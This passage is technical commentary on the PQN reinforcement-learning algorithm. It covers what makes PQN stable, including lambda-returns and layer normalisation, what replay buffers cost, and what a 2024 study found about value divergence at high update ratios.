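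Other parts of PQN probably contribute to its stability. Its data come from the current exploration policy, so they are less off-policy than a buffer of old transitions. Its targets average over several reward steps, with λ = 0.65, so they bootstrap less. On the ten Atari games, this setting did much better than one-step targets. Layer normalisation also improved the scores significantly. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch, sometimes made the scores worse.

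With a buffer of a million transitions, PQN reached the same final performance but took about six times as long, probably because of the time spent reading from the buffer. A large buffer therefore isn't necessary when a fast simulator can supply new data.

When data are hard to collect, a learner may instead make many updates per transition. *Dissecting Deep RL With High Update Ratios* (2024) finds that value estimates can then diverge early in training. Preventing the divergence let agents keep learning without periodic resets of their weights. PQN makes about one-sixteenth as many updates as double DQN on the same number of Atari frames, so its Atari results give little evidence about stability when updates far outnumber new transitions.
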